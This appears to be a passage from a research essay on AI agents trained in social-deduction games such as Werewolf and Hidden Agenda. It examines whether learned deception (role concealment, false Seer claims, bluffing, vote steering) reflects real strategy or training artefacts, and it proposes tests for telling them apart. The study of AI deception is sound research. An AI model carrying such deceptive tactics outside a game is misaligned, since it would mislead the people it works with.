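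Sarkar and colleagues only partly tested their agents with unfamiliar partners, because the frozen crewmate was present throughout training. The other agents could not change its habits, but they could get used to them. The impostors did adapt, but the researchers measured the effect on the crew's win rate, not on what the crewmates said. The comparison with the untrained model is clearer, because its messages were mostly unfocused, while the trained crewmates often named the impostor.

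The pairs in *Hidden Agenda* fail the repetition test because they were typical of only two of the ten runs that trained with information about roles. They may still be real in those two. They were not typical of any run with the plain agent, which trained without that information, but this could easily be chance. If the agent's design made no difference, both runs would be ones with role information about 24% of the time.

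Jiang and colleagues trained their Werewolves against villagers that were also learning. The paper reports how often the Werewolves concealed their role, but breaks this down only by whether they survived or were eliminated.

Zhang and colleagues chose their measure of vote steering before training because it was also the reward. Their entry in the last row is only "partly" because the Minion could pick a target whom others already suspected.

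### Is there a sharp line?

One could object that the silent crewmates did have a strategy, since they were trying to win a particular game against a particular impostor and almost always did. People rely on conventions too, and we don't call a bridge partnership's bidding system a defect just because strangers can't follow it. On this view, when researchers call a winning habit an artefact, the problem is that they built the wrong game.

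An arbitrary convention can be a good strategy, and whether it is arbitrary matters less than what happens when others find out about it. The card labels A and B in Carminati and colleagues' example are arbitrary, but they are part of optimal play. They work even when the minority knows about them, while silence stops working as soon as the impostor copies it.

The better reply to the objection is that "strategy" usually implies more than success in the original set-up. When researchers report that crewmates have learned to identify impostors, readers will expect them to do so with a different teammate or on a different map. But the silent crewmates would vote out an innocent new teammate for talking. Their habit was a response to one group's behaviour, and that description is accurate whether or not one also calls the habit a strategy.

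A behaviour may survive some changes and not others, so it makes sense to report which ones it survived. It would be unreasonable to require it to survive all of them, because good players stop bluffing when it no longer helps them. A bluff should therefore disappear if a change removes the reason for it. Changing names or partners usually leaves that reason in place, so the bluff should continue.

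Researchers could test the false Seer claim in Werewolf by changing the players' names and, separately, by making the claim riskier. A Werewolf that makes the claim for strategic reasons should still make it when the names are different. To make false claims riskier, the researchers could have eliminated players reveal their roles, then train the agents further. If the Werewolf kept making the claim just as often, even though it now lost more games by doing so, the claim would look more like a habit from its training text.
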